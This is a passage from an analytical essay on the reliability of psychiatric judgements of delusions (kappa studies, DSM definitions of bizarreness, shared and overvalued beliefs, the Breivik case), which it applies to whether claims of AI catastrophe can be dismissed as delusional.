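Researchers have not settled on a standard for a good kappa. Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Diagnosing delusions*, use a common scheme in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, note that psychiatrists have lowered their standards over time. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the researchers who ran the DSM-5 field trials called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".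 The 0.52 in the example is therefore moderate under the common scheme, unsatisfactory by Spitzer and Fleiss's standard, and good by that of the DSM-5 field trials.

### Agreement on delusions in general

Bell and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found a mean kappa of 0.69 for delusions in general, which is substantial agreement on their scheme. But the individual figures vary a lot, even within one study. In 1982 Endicott and colleagues compared several sets of diagnostic criteria, and kappa ranged from 0.81 for delusions under one set to 0.28 for "widespread delusions" under another.

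Some of the higher figures also come from favourable conditions. In one study that reached 0.88, the raters had completed systematic training and then watched videotaped interviews. In a small World Health Organization study, the clinicians may have discussed their findings before deciding. Psychiatrists in an ordinary clinic hold their own interviews and may ask different questions, so 0.69 is probably too high for everyday practice.

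### What "bizarre" has meant

Psychiatrists took the idea of a bizarre delusion from two sources. According to Cermolacce, Sass and Parnas (2010), in *What is Bizarre in Bizarre Delusions?*, Emil Kraepelin, who gave schizophrenia its modern outline under another name, called its delusions nonsensical, while Jaspers called them incomprehensible. Kraepelin's word is about the content of the belief, while Jaspers's is about its origin. Successive editions of the American manual have drawn on both ideas:

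- DSM-III (1980) required content that is "patently absurd" and has no possible basis in fact.
- DSM-III-R (1987) required something that the person's culture would regard as totally implausible.
- DSM-IV (1994) required the belief to be clearly implausible, not understandable and not derived from ordinary life experiences.
- DSM-5 (2013) kept much the same definition as DSM-IV but gave bizarreness less weight in diagnosis.

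A belief can be bizarre under one wording and not under another. A woman's belief that a dead neighbour's curse has withered her arm is bizarre by the 1980 wording, since curses have no basis in fact, but not by the 1987 wording if everyone around her believes in curses. Cermolacce and colleagues also complain that the manuals barely explain the terms they use to define bizarreness, such as "implausible".

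Whether a delusion was classed as bizarre used to affect diagnosis. Under DSM-IV, one bizarre delusion was enough to meet the symptom requirement for schizophrenia, although the patient also had to have been ill for long enough and be suffering or functioning badly. In practice, only 4% to 8% of patients with schizophrenia owed their diagnosis to this rule.

DSM-5 removed the rule. It also stopped calling delusions "erroneous". *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* (2013), which sets out the reasoning for the new chapter, explains that it is often difficult or impossible to establish that a belief is false.

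The new edition also allowed bizarre delusions in delusional disorder, which earlier editions had restricted to non-bizarre ones, such as a belief that the police are watching. Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026) argue in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* that even if bizarre delusions aren't specific to schizophrenia, that is no reason to include them in delusional disorder in particular. They found no studies that supported the change. ICD-11 still excludes delusions of outside influence or control from delusional disorder. So a patient whose only symptom is a belief that someone else moves his limbs could be diagnosed with delusional disorder under the American manual but not under ICD-11.

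### Colleagues and strangers

Bell and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.52 for bizarre delusions. The mean fell to 0.39 when they excluded four studies in which the raters had trained together, conferred, or belonged to the researchers' own circle.

Three studies in the review show how much the choice of raters may matter. Flaum, Arndt and Andreasen (1991), in *The reliability of “bizarre” delusions*, asked psychiatrists with widely varying experience to sort a list of delusional ideas into bizarre and non-bizarre. Spitzer, First and colleagues (1993), in *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions*, had a small team apply three definitions to the delusions of real patients. Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995) objected that this team consisted of the authors and their associates, who could be expected to think alike, and used a random sample of psychiatrists instead. At the opposite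 extreme, the raters in a fourth study, by Goldman and colleagues (1992), had met every week for a year and a half to discuss how to rate symptoms, including bizarre delusions.

| Study | Raters | Material | Kappa for "bizarre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaum and colleagues | 45 psychiatrists, from residents to experts | 40 delusional ideas | Below 0.40 |
| Mojtabai and Nicholson | Psychiatrists chosen at random | Written vignettes | 0.38 to 0.43 |
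| Spitzer and colleagues | 12 authors and associates | 180 delusions, each from a different patient | 0.64 with the DSM-III-R definition |
| Goldman and colleagues | A team with 18 months of weekly discussions | Structured interviews | 0.78 |

Better definitions don't seem to help much. Flaum and colleagues found low kappas among both experts and residents, with or without a structured definition. Spitzer and colleagues tried two alternatives to the DSM-III-R wording. One was about as reliable as the original, with a kappa of 0.65, and the other was less reliable, with a kappa of 0.45.

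Working together probably helps because colleagues come to agree on how to classify borderline cases. Suppose that out of 100 delusions, every clinician would call 20 bizarre and another 20 not bizarre, and the other 60 are unclear. Two clinicians who have never worked together, and who in effect toss a coin over each unclear case, will match on about 30 of the 60, which brings their total agreement to about 70 of the 100. If each calls half of the delusions bizarre, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is about 0.40.

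Suppose two colleagues share some conventions, such as counting any delusion about an outside force as bizarre. If their conventions settle 30 of the unclear cases and they each toss a coin for the other 30, they will agree on 40 + 30 + 15 = 85 cases. Their kappa is 0.70, although they know no more than the strangers about the patients or about what is possible.

These studies also used different delusions, and a set with more clear-cut examples would raise kappa whoever judged it, so the choice of raters may explain only part of the gap. The random sample is still the best guide to how far psychiatrists in general agree about bizarreness, and its kappa is about 0.4.

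### Bombs at a computer factory

Rahman, Hartz and colleagues (2020) found much higher agreement in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*. At a 2018 conference workshop, they gave 109 forensic psychiatrists 12 short fictional cases, most of them about crimes. The psychiatrists chose one of three explanations for each case: a delusion, an obsession, or an extreme overvalued belief, which is a belief shared with a group, held with intense commitment and sometimes acted on violently. They had definitions of all three. The combined kappa was 0.99 for the four delusion cases, 0.98 for the four obsession cases and 0.91 for the four extreme overvalued belief cases.

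In one case, a 35-year-old man plants bombs at a factory that builds computers, and the police arrest him before anyone is hurt. He tells them that computers are ruining the planet. He belongs to an environmental group and goes to meetings that advocate violence to save the Earth. He thinks he is a hero and that other members will follow his lead. He has no psychiatric history and no current symptoms, and the examiner notices only that he gets louder when he explains himself. The intended answer was extreme overvalued belief, and kappa for this case was 0.91.

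In a contrasting case, a man stabbed his neighbour to death because he thought the neighbour was a space alien. He was dishevelled, his speech was disorganised, and he had covered his windows and vents with rubbish bags and duct tape. Agreement on this case was almost perfect (kappa = 0.99).

Rahman and colleagues deliberately wrote simple cases on which they expected high agreement. All four people with delusions have disorganised or rambling speech, and three also hear voices. The four with extreme overvalued beliefs all share them with a group or with people online, and none has any sign of psychosis. The people with obsessions are troubled by unwanted thoughts. A psychiatrist could therefore classify all 12 cases correctly without considering whether computers are ruining the planet.

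Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that real cases may be very different, and that a person with schizophrenia could have delusions and extreme overvalued beliefs at the same time. The psychiatrists could not answer "normal belief" or "no diagnosis". Only the definition of extreme overvalued belief mentions violence, which may have made psychiatrists more likely to choose that answer when the case involved a crime. The experiment shows that psychiatrists can apply the three definitions when the accompanying signs are clear. It provides much less evidence about whether they would agree on a composed, articulate person with a frightening belief.

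The psychiatrists agreed least about a man who has released sarin, a nerve agent, on an underground train. He says that people must die so that their souls can reach the planet Jupiter, and everyone in his church believes the same about souls. The clues to the intended answer are as plain as in the factory case, but kappa was only 0.73. Rahman and colleagues suspect that some psychiatrists treated the strange content as a sign of delusion, as earlier editions of the manual had encouraged.

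### Studies since 2020

Boberg and colleagues ran a much larger study with less obvious cases, though they asked for a full diagnosis and not just whether there was a delusion. In 19 countries, 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry each received one or two of nine written cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors with the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. This is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, a measure similar to kappa that uses the same scale and allows for many raters.

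Psychiatrists did not do better than residents to a statistically significant degree, and years of experience made no significant difference. Doctors disagreed most about schizophrenia and the related schizotypal disorder. In one schizophrenia case, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, whereas 94% recognised a case of bipolar disorder. Boberg and colleagues think agreement is probably lower still in ordinary practice, because the doctors in their study all read identical information.

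*The Italian ICD-11 field trial* found a kappa of 0.85 for schizophrenia, but its clinicians rated each patient jointly. They heard the same answers at the same time, so they could hardly disagree about what the patient reported. But Boberg and colleagues' doctors also had identical information, so joint rating can't fully explain the gap. The mix of cases and the available diagnoses probably matter too.

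Ishigaki, Shimada and colleagues (2023) looked at beliefs directly. In *Reliability and validity of the Nepean Beliefs Scale*, they had pairs of nurses or occupational therapists rate the beliefs of 28 people with long-standing schizophrenia. One patient thought a neighbour got through his locked door to spread poison powder. Agreement on the total score was 0.85, where 1 is again perfect. The raters came from two hospitals, but each pair worked at the same hospital and had trained with the same ten-minute video.

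Two related studies in 2026 used chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from AI chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used 28 codes to label messages for features such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The raters' kappa was 0.61, even though they were the researchers themselves and had revised the codebook over three rounds of comparing answers.

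In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question about the same logs, which was whether a given message endorsed a delusion. They counted a message as doing so if its writer seemed to believe something physically impossible, logically impossible or highly implausible. Agreement (kappa) among three human raters was 0.60 for the chatbots' messages and 0.53 for the users'.

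### Is implausibility the hard part?

These results suggest that agreement weakens when judges have to rate implausibility itself. Excluding the problematic studies, the mean kappa is 0.69 for delusions but 0.39 for bizarre delusions. Junginger and colleagues, in one of the studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, found a weaker contrast, with agreement of 0.46 to 0.78 on delusions and 0.45 on bizarreness. The drop in the Jupiter case also fits this pattern, as does the modest agreement that Mehta and colleagues found with a definition based on impossibility.

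But some results point the other way. Ishigaki and colleagues' raters scored five aspects of each belief, and their agreement was 0.70 on how reasonable the belief was, 0.75 on conviction and 0.66 on how hard the patient resisted the belief. Endicott and colleagues' raters reached 0.66 on bizarre delusions under one set of criteria but only 0.29 under DSM-III. The chat-log raters also had to decide whether a user was serious, joking or telling a story, which may have caused as much disagreement as judging plausibility did.

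Other judgements that require interpretation can be just as unreliable. When Hayashi and colleagues asked patients how their delusions began, agreement between raters was 0.58 on whether a memory had taken on a special meaning, a question that has little to do with plausibility.

Comparing agreement on delusions with agreement on bizarre delusions is also a little unfair, because the second judgment is harder. A rater looking for delusions in general may see some people who plainly have none, while a rater looking for bizarre ones has to distinguish some delusions from others. Some of the fall in kappa would probably occur with any finer distinction.

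So a weaker form of the claim holds up. People can agree about implausibility when they share a convention or when the example is extreme, such as a man who says he has no blood. Otherwise, agreement among psychiatrists is poor, and neither experience nor a better definition has improved it much.

### Agreement and accuracy

Even perfect agreement between clinicians wouldn't show that they were right. Two clinicians who believe that nobody could be tapping a patient's telephone will agree that she has a delusion when she says it is tapped, and both will be wrong if it is.

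In lie detection, for example, Scientific Content Analysis is a method for judging from a written statement whether its author is telling the truth. In *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts*, raters applied 12 of its criteria to true and invented stories. They largely agreed on which features each story contained, with a mean kappa of 0.77 for the true stories and 0.78 for the invented ones, but those features did not separate the true stories from the invented ones.

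A patient's diagnosis can also depend on the method psychiatrists use. *Does method matter?* compared diagnoses from a standard structured interview with those from a comprehensive assessment based on several interviews, for 55 patients during their first admission with psychosis. Kappa between the two methods was only 0.21. The structured interview took place an average of 41 days after admission, and some patients may have changed by then. Even so, a kappa this low suggests that at least one of the methods was often wrong, however well two people using the same method might agree.

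Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two incompatible diagnoses can't both be right. In Boberg and colleagues' study, pairs of doctors disagreed about 45% of the time. If every case has a single correct diagnosis, each of those pairs made at least one mistake, so at least about 22% of all the diagnoses were wrong. The error rate was 34% when measured against reference diagnoses approved by senior psychiatrists, but those are themselves a consensus among experts, since there is no blood test for schizophrenia. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* states that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy in court assessments.

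### "Absurd on sight"

Someone who calls an AI catastrophe claim absurd on sight is judging it by its content alone. Psychiatrists reach a kappa of only about 0.4 when they judge how bizarre a delusion is, and untrained critics have no obvious reason to do better. None of these studies asked clinicians to rate an AI catastrophe claim, so they don't show how far psychiatrists would agree about one.

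The claim that AI could cause human extinction also fits the manuals' wordings badly. The 1980 wording requires a belief to have no possible basis in fact, but the RAND researchers whom Hamiel quotes could not rule extinction out. The 1987 wording requires the believer's culture to find the belief totally implausible, which is hard to maintain when senators from both parties take it seriously. The DSM-IV wording comes closest, since superintelligence isn't part of ordinary life. But it also requires the belief to be impossible to understand, and most people can understand why someone might fear a rival more capable than humanity. By contrast, a man who says that an AI puts thoughts into his head would probably have a bizarre delusion under all three wordings.

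Even a truly bizarre claim would not prove that the believer is ill. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that strange content can be a sign of pathology but is never pathological in itself. Otherwise, everyone who believes in telekinesis would have a pathological belief. Cermolacce and colleagues similarly think that a clinician cannot judge bizarreness by content alone and must also find out how the patient experiences the belief, which nobody can learn from a post on X.

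First impressions are even less reliable when new technology is involved. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two centuries of delusions about machines, from an "air loom" that a London patient thought was controlling him in 1810 to hacked phones and mind-reading algorithms. It concludes that clinicians now need to understand the technology to tell a proportionate worry about privacy from a delusion. A psychiatrist who doesn't know what spyware can do may misjudge a patient who says her phone is listening to her. Similarly, someone's sense of what is absurd in AI is unreliable if it is based on the systems of 2020.

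Agreement counts for more when people have reached their views separately, though they may still be wrong. If critics who all find the claim ridiculous have spent years reading the same blogs and going to the same conferences, their agreement counts for less, like that of the raters who met every week for 18 months. The same is true of Hubinger and Marks, who work at the same company and both find the danger real.

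## Beliefs shared with a culture or an online group

A group's agreement can also protect its members from a diagnosis, because DSM-5 exempts beliefs that a person's culture or subculture accepts. But having colleagues who share his fear doesn't by itself rule out that Hubinger is deluded. A man who thinks the police are beaming voices into his skull can now find plenty of people online who say the same is happening to them, and most psychiatrists would still consider him deluded.

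### Why the manuals exempt shared beliefs

People learn most of their beliefs from other people. A girl raised in a village that honours its dead may believe that her great-grandmother hears her prayers, and she learned this the same way other children learn that the Earth is round. A delusion is supposed to be a symptom of illness, and if her upbringing explains the belief, a clinician doesn't need an illness to explain it. So the exemption for culturally shared beliefs seems to have a reasonable theoretical basis, though critics say it has none.

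The exemption mainly stops psychiatrists from misdiagnosing people whose background they don't know. The forensic psychiatrist Tahir Rahman (2018) cites a study that asked 343 religious psychiatric outpatients whether demons had helped to cause their illness. This belief was most common in patients with schizophrenia, at 56%, but 48% of those with anxiety disorders also held it. A psychiatrist who counted it as a delusion would have diagnosed psychosis in almost half of the patients with anxiety disorders, and might have given them antipsychotics they didn't need. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* (Pierre, 2020) gives the example of koro, a man's belief that his penis is retracting into his body. It sounds like a delusion, but according to DSM-5, some cultures recognise it as a way of expressing distress.

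A clinician can use the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions in DSM-5, to find out what a patient's community accepts. The clinician asks patients to describe the problem in their own words, then asks what they think is causing it and what their family, friends and community think. Another version is for relatives and friends. Suppose a man says that a jinn, a spirit in Islamic belief, is living in his chest. His brothers also believe in jinn, but they think he is ill. An imam may be able to say whether others at his mosque would recognise his experience or find it strange, as his brothers do.

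The clinician has to check each part of the belief separately. Pierre points out that someone who believes God speaks to people will easily find others who agree, but someone who believes God has made him the Messiah will not. For religious beliefs, the British psychiatrist Andrew Sims suggested further signs of illness, which a psychiatrist can look for without deciding whether God exists. They include symptoms in other areas of life and a later life that follows the course of an illness rather than being enriched by the experience. Rahman, Resnick and Harry (2016), in *Anders Breivik*, recommend looking for the same signs with other extreme beliefs.

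However, relatives' agreement can mislead, because a person with a delusion sometimes passes it on to someone close, usually a more passive partner or relative. DSM-IV called this shared psychotic disorder. The usual treatment was to separate the two people. Pierre notes that this implied the second person was impressionable and not really psychotic. Two people in one house can therefore hold the same belief, one as a symptom and the other because they picked it up from the first.

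### How much delusions vary between countries

Pappa, Baah and colleagues (2025), in *Delusional Themes are More Varied Than Previously Assumed*, pooled 155 studies of 240,901 patients with psychosis in 37 countries. Persecution was the most common theme, affecting about 57% of patients. Among studies that used established rating scales, the researchers found no link between patients' culture and the themes of their delusions. This suggests that delusions are not simply exaggerated local beliefs, which one would expect to differ between countries about as much as religions do.

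Some regional differences appeared when the analysis also included studies in which clinicians had used their own categories. Jealousy was more common in southern Asia and the Middle East than in English-speaking countries, and guilt was more common in eastern Europe. Most themes still varied little.

This stability may partly reflect how researchers count. Themes are broad, so a man who fears a witch and a man who fears the secret police both go under persecution. Cultural groupings are broad too, and The Mental Elf's *Widening the lens on delusions* lists India, Iran and the Philippines in the same group. The exemption may also contribute, because clinicians who follow it leave out locally accepted beliefs, which probably vary the most.

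Culture may therefore affect who the persecutor is more than whether there is one. If so, a psychiatrist who has never met anyone who believes in witches can still notice that a patient thinks a witch has singled him out. Pappa and colleagues also found that delusions were more often about family members than about neighbours or the police, which suggests they tend to concern the patient's own relationships.

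### Ten websites about mind control

The exemption was easier to apply when most of a person's subculture lived nearby and a clinician could ask them. Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006), in *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet*, tested whether people could now form a subculture around their delusions. They collected 40 personal accounts from the web, ten by people who said that someone was controlling their minds and ten each about cancer, depression and being stalked. They printed all the accounts in the same format and gave them to three psychiatrists who did not know the study's purpose.

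All three psychiatrists judged that all ten mind-control accounts expressed delusions. Of their 30 diagnoses, 29 were schizophrenia and one was delusional disorder. Seven of the ten writers mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

Bell and colleagues then mapped the links from these sites. Getting from one site to another took 1.6 links on average, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. Two sites with a link to the same third site were linked to each other about 16% of the time, compared with 1% in the random network. In three known social networks, one of them a university karate club, this figure was between 59% and 75%. So the writers belonged to a community, though a loosely connected one.

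Bell and colleagues concluded that the exemption leads to a paradox. If a shared belief can't be a delusion, a person with a delusion could "cure" it by finding people online who agree.

The paradox is weaker if we look at what the writers shared. One blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and a telepathic amplifier, another the Dutch government and a network of transmitters, and a third ex-military neighbours. Several themes recurred, including MKULTRA, a real CIA project that tested methods of controlling behaviour, mostly drugs, on people who had not consented. The writers could all agree that governments have tried to control minds, and perhaps that they still do. But this doesn't mean that anyone else accepted the story about the Dutch transmitters. A link from one writer's site to another's shows only that the first writer knew of the second site.

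Belief in gang stalking is a harder case. Pierre considers these beliefs textbook paranoid delusions when he looks at them individually, but an online community confirms them, including each believer's claim to be a victim. Read literally, the exemption for shared beliefs would cover even "they are after me".

It helps to ask what the person believed before finding the group. Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008) quotes a member of one such community who had felt that "maybe there were others" but was not sure until he found it. Someone like this already has the conviction when he joins, so the group can't explain where it came from. Other people may arrive with only a strange experience, such as hearing voices, and adopt the group's explanation that microwaves are to blame. The experience may be a symptom even though they learned the explanation in an ordinary way. A clinician can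 only find this out by asking, and according to *The Mental Status Examination in the Age of the Internet*, patients often don't volunteer information about their internet use.

It is unclear whether these groups do more good or harm, and Bell and colleagues left the question open. The member said that finding the community was a big relief. But Ralph Hoffman, a psychiatrist whom Neuroanthropology also quotes, thought that delusions tend to fade unless something keeps reinforcing them, and a forum full of fellow victims could reinforce them every day.

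### The overvalued idea

Long before the internet, psychiatrists used the term "overvalued idea" for intense beliefs that people can share. *Extreme Overvalued Belief and the Legacy of Carl Wernicke* (Rahman, Meloy and Bauer, 2019) traces the term to Wernicke, a German neuropsychiatrist who introduced it in 1892. He thought that a person's ideas normally keep one another in check, but that after an emotional experience one of them can go unchecked and take over the person's behaviour. People regard an overvalued idea as justified and as an expression of who they are, whereas an obsession is unwelcome and a primary delusion seems to come from nowhere.

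One of Wernicke's cases was a 40-year-old science teacher at a girls' school. She believed a male colleague was interested in her, at first because he could see her through her classroom window. After a disturbance at work she entered a psychiatric hospital, whose director declared her incurably insane. Wernicke examined her, saw nothing odd in her behaviour and was astonished by the verdict. She recovered after the man left the school to travel overseas.

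Wernicke also thought that people could share overvalued ideas. Whole societies have them about honour or cleanliness, and several people who feel that a court has wronged them in the same way may act together.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, used the concept of the overvalued idea to explain terrorism. He wrote that a person with such an idea "relishes, amplifies, and defends it". His examples included Adolf Hitler and John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. Brown was right that slavery was evil, so we can't judge whether an idea is true by whether it is overvalued in McHugh's sense.

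In 2016, Rahman, Resnick and Harry adapted McHugh's description to define the extreme overvalued belief, which, by definition, others in the person's group also hold. Their definition also included the claim that such a belief usually goes with an abnormal personality, but the 2019 version omits it.

DSM-5 and ICD-11 define the original term, "overvalued idea", differently. In DSM-5, an overvalued idea is one that the person's culture or subculture does *not* ordinarily accept, whereas Wernicke thought people could share such ideas. ICD-11 is closer to Wernicke's view, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025). Under ICD-11, a fairly conventional religious or political idea can be overvalued if the person holds it so intensely that it disrupts their life. A man who neglects his children to campaign for his party's tax policy might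 therefore have an overvalued idea under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5.

How widely a belief is shared also depends on how one describes it. John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981 to win the love of the actress Jodie Foster. Rahman, Meloy and Bauer argue that he had an extreme overvalued belief and not a delusion, partly because many people are passionate about celebrities. But hardly anyone believes that shooting a president would win Foster's love. If we describe beliefs as loosely as "passion for celebrities", almost every delusion is shared, since a man who thinks that MI5 reads his thoughts agrees with millions of people that MI5 watches someone. The term "extreme overvalued belief" fits Ted Kaczynski better, because radical environmentalists independently hold views similar to his. Kaczynski, whose letter bombs killed three people, insisted that his hostility to modern technology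 was a theory and not a delusion.

### Anders Breivik

The best-known test of the exemption in court came from Norway. On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 more, most of them by shooting, at a summer camp held by the Labour Party's youth wing on the island of Utøya. Hours earlier he had emailed several thousand people a 1,500-page tract against Islam, Marxism and multiculturalism. Under Norwegian law, a court could not punish someone who was psychotic at the time of the crime, regardless of intent, so whether Breivik could be punished depended on his diagnosis.

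The first two psychiatrists to assess Breivik, Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim, diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. *Delusions and Responsibility for Action* (Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli, 2013) describes the beliefs that struck them. Breivik said he led an order called the Knights Templar and had attended its founding in London in 2002, though the police concluded that the order did not exist. He also said he would soon be regent of Norway and could decide who there lived or died.

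The diagnosis caused a public outcry, and the court appointed two more psychiatrists, Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen. They found no psychosis and diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder with pathological lying. Both teams agreed that Breivik had no hallucinations and that his grandiosity was pathological, but they interpreted the rest of the evidence in opposite ways.

| Evidence | First team | Second team |
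|---|---|---|
| Claims about his own importance | Delusions of grandeur | Narcissism and compulsive lying |
| Rambling passages in the tract | Disordered thought and invented words | Text he had copied from others and edited |
| Withdrawal from other people before the attack | A symptom of schizophrenia | Secrecy while he planned |

On 24 August 2012, Oslo District Court (2012) found Breivik sane and sentenced him to 21 years. The court held that other right-wing extremists shared his beliefs. According to Rahman and colleagues, it also said that the first team should have consulted experts on right-wing ideology before judging his grandiose ideas culturally implausible. This criticism was fair, because psychiatrists who don't know what extremists write to one another can't tell which of a defendant's ideas are his own, just as they couldn't judge a belief about jinn without knowing anything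 about Islam.

But the exemption could cover only some of what Breivik believed. Many other extremists shared his belief that Muslims were destroying Europe, but there is no evidence that anyone else thought he was the future regent of Norway. Bortolotti and colleagues call the racist beliefs "mundane" and the beliefs about his own role "idiosyncratic". A person can have delusions within an ideology shared with others, and the first team saw Breivik this way.

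To show that Breivik was sane, the second team therefore needed another explanation for his idiosyncratic beliefs, and the one it had was boasting. By the time of its interviews, he had backed away from many of his wildest claims, and he suggested that he had only wanted to believe in his role in the order. That is consistent with boasting, but also with a reading by the Norwegian psychiatrist Ingrid Melle, whom Bortolotti and colleagues cite, that he had schizophrenia all along and his symptoms had become milder in the months between the two assessments. Whether others shared his politics doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

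### Pierre's objections and Rahman's reply

Rahman and his co-authors think that their term, "extreme overvalued belief", would have made the Breivik case simpler. Pierre disagrees, arguing that Breivik's grandest beliefs, which may have been his main reason for killing, don't meet the definition because they were not shared. The definition also doesn't allow for shared delusions, such as those about gang stalking. Rahman and colleagues obtained near-perfect agreement with fictional cases, but Pierre doesn't think this answers the problem, because none of the cases included a shared delusion.

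He also objects to the word "extreme". The people in those cases held their beliefs no more firmly than people with delusions do, and it was mostly their actions that were extreme. The term therefore can't explain why one believer becomes violent when thousands of others do not. He suspects its main use would be to help prosecutors defeat insanity defences. He would rather measure how convinced and preoccupied a person is, and use what psychologists, sociologists and political scientists know about conspiracy theories and cults.

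Rahman (2020), in *Letters*, replied that psychiatrists rely too much on symptom checklists and should classify disorders by their causes. He argued that delusions, obsessions and overvalued ideas once had clear boundaries that have since blurred, and that concise definitions could also help defendants who really are psychotic. This is a reasonable defence of definitions, but it doesn't address shared delusions or Breivik's claim to command an order of knights. Classifying beliefs by cause would arguably support Pierre's position too, since two people can share a belief that illness caused in only one of them.

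Researchers have not settled the argument. Kristinsdottir and colleagues mapped the keywords of 4,968 publications since 2005 on extreme, overvalued, radical and delusion-like beliefs. Psychiatrists and psychologists mostly wrote about disorders such as schizophrenia and depression, while social scientists wrote about terrorism and politics, often using different terms for similar beliefs. Kristinsdottir and colleagues call it "close to impossible" to estimate how common overvalued beliefs are or how much violence they cause, because researchers define them so differently. They still consider the extreme overvalued belief a useful concept, but a keyword map can't establish which definition is best.

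### Where AI catastrophe claims stand

People make AI catastrophe claims in AI laboratories, in universities and in online communities that have discussed them for years. Most believers could probably name the book, colleague or blog that persuaded them. Someone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares and is frightened by the argument has learned the belief in an ordinary way, so the DSM-5 exemption for beliefs accepted in a person's culture or subculture fits the general claim that AI could cause human extinction.

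When many people share a belief, illness is a less likely explanation for it, but that doesn't show whether the belief is true. LeCun's view that there is nothing to worry about and Hubinger's opposing view are each common in some circles, and they can't both be right.

The exemption also covers only the beliefs that the group accepts. Hubinger's colleagues may agree that superintelligence could kill everyone. But if one of them announced that a superintelligence already existed and was sending him warnings through the office lights, the others would presumably be alarmed about his mental health.

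The lack of a group that shares a belief also proves little. Someone who had worked out the same fear alone in 1940 would have had no subculture to appeal to, and neither does anyone else with a new idea. Being alone in a belief doesn't make it a delusion under DSM-5, which also requires obvious proof against the belief. Under ICD-11's wording, being alone may be enough for the belief to count as a delusion.

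### Size, expertise and dissent

The size of the group that holds a belief matters a little when a clinician wants to know whether a patient could have picked it up from others, because the patient is more likely to have come across a belief that many people hold. But a group of two is enough if the clinician can trace how one person persuaded the other.

The size of a group is much less useful for judging whether its belief is true than how its members reached that belief. Suppose five people examine a claim separately, and each is 1.5 times as likely to end up believing it if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ratios of independent judgements multiply, so if all five come to believe the claim, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Now suppose that only one such person examines the claim and comes to believe it, and 999 others believe it only because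 that person told them. The combined ratio for all 1,000 is still 1.5, because the other 999 made no independent judgement.

Expertise raises each person's ratio, but only if it is about the question at hand. One expert with a ratio of 4 provides more evidence than three of the people in the example, whose combined ratio is about 3.4. A lifelong astrologer knows a great deal about astrology but is no better than anyone else at predicting the future. People become reliable judges when they regularly find out whether they were right. AI researchers get this feedback about how models behave, but so far have had none about whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Their agreement is therefore good evidence for the first steps of the argument but weaker evidence for the last.

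Dissent matters because a group that drives out doubters will look unanimous whether or not its belief is true. Imagine that 100 people examine a claim, which 60 of them would accept if it were true and 40 if it were false. If everyone stays and speaks freely, the number of believers gives an outsider evidence of whether the claim is true. But if the doubters leave or keep quiet, the outsider finds only believers in either case.

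Wernicke thought that contradictory evidence normally corrects an overvalued idea over time. Rahman and colleagues fear that social media prevents this by showing people more of what they already like.

Experiments offer some support for the importance of dissent. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the actors. They conformed more often as the number of actors rose to about three, but adding more made little difference. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Judging lines among strangers is very different from judging AI among friends, and some participants probably conformed without believing what they said.

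The field of AI as a whole does well on this test. Two of its most eminent researchers, Hinton and LeCun, disagree in public about whether AI could end humanity, so everyone in the field must have heard both views. Surveys of AI researchers are also useful here because they reach people outside any one circle.

Individual laboratories and online communities are harder to judge. People who fear AI are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so some of the agreement inside a safety team existed before its members met. Marks's observation that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority is ambiguous for the same reason. Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen more, or because less worried colleagues have left.

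Critics who call these groups cults are partly making a claim about how the groups treat dissent, and outsiders can check some of it. When Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger and the chief executive publicly agreed with much of what he had said. They showed unusual tolerance, but toward someone who thought the company was not worried enough. It would be more informative to know what happens to a safety researcher who tells colleagues that the danger is small.

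## True reports that were diagnosed as delusions

A person can be right even when no group supports them and everyone around them contradicts them. Clinicians sometimes misdiagnose such a person as delusional. Psychologists call this mistake the Martha Mitchell effect, after a woman who told reporters the truth about part of the Watergate scandal.

### Martha Mitchell

Martha Mitchell's husband, John, was running President Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign after serving as his attorney general. She was famous for phoning reporters in the evening, after a drink, with gossip from her husband's papers. The Mitchells were in California in June 1972 when police caught burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in Washington's Watergate complex. John flew home and told a security man, Steve King, to keep the news from her. She got a newspaper anyway and saw that one of the arrested men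 was James McCord, the campaign's security director and her daughter's bodyguard. The campaign was denying any connection with the burglary.

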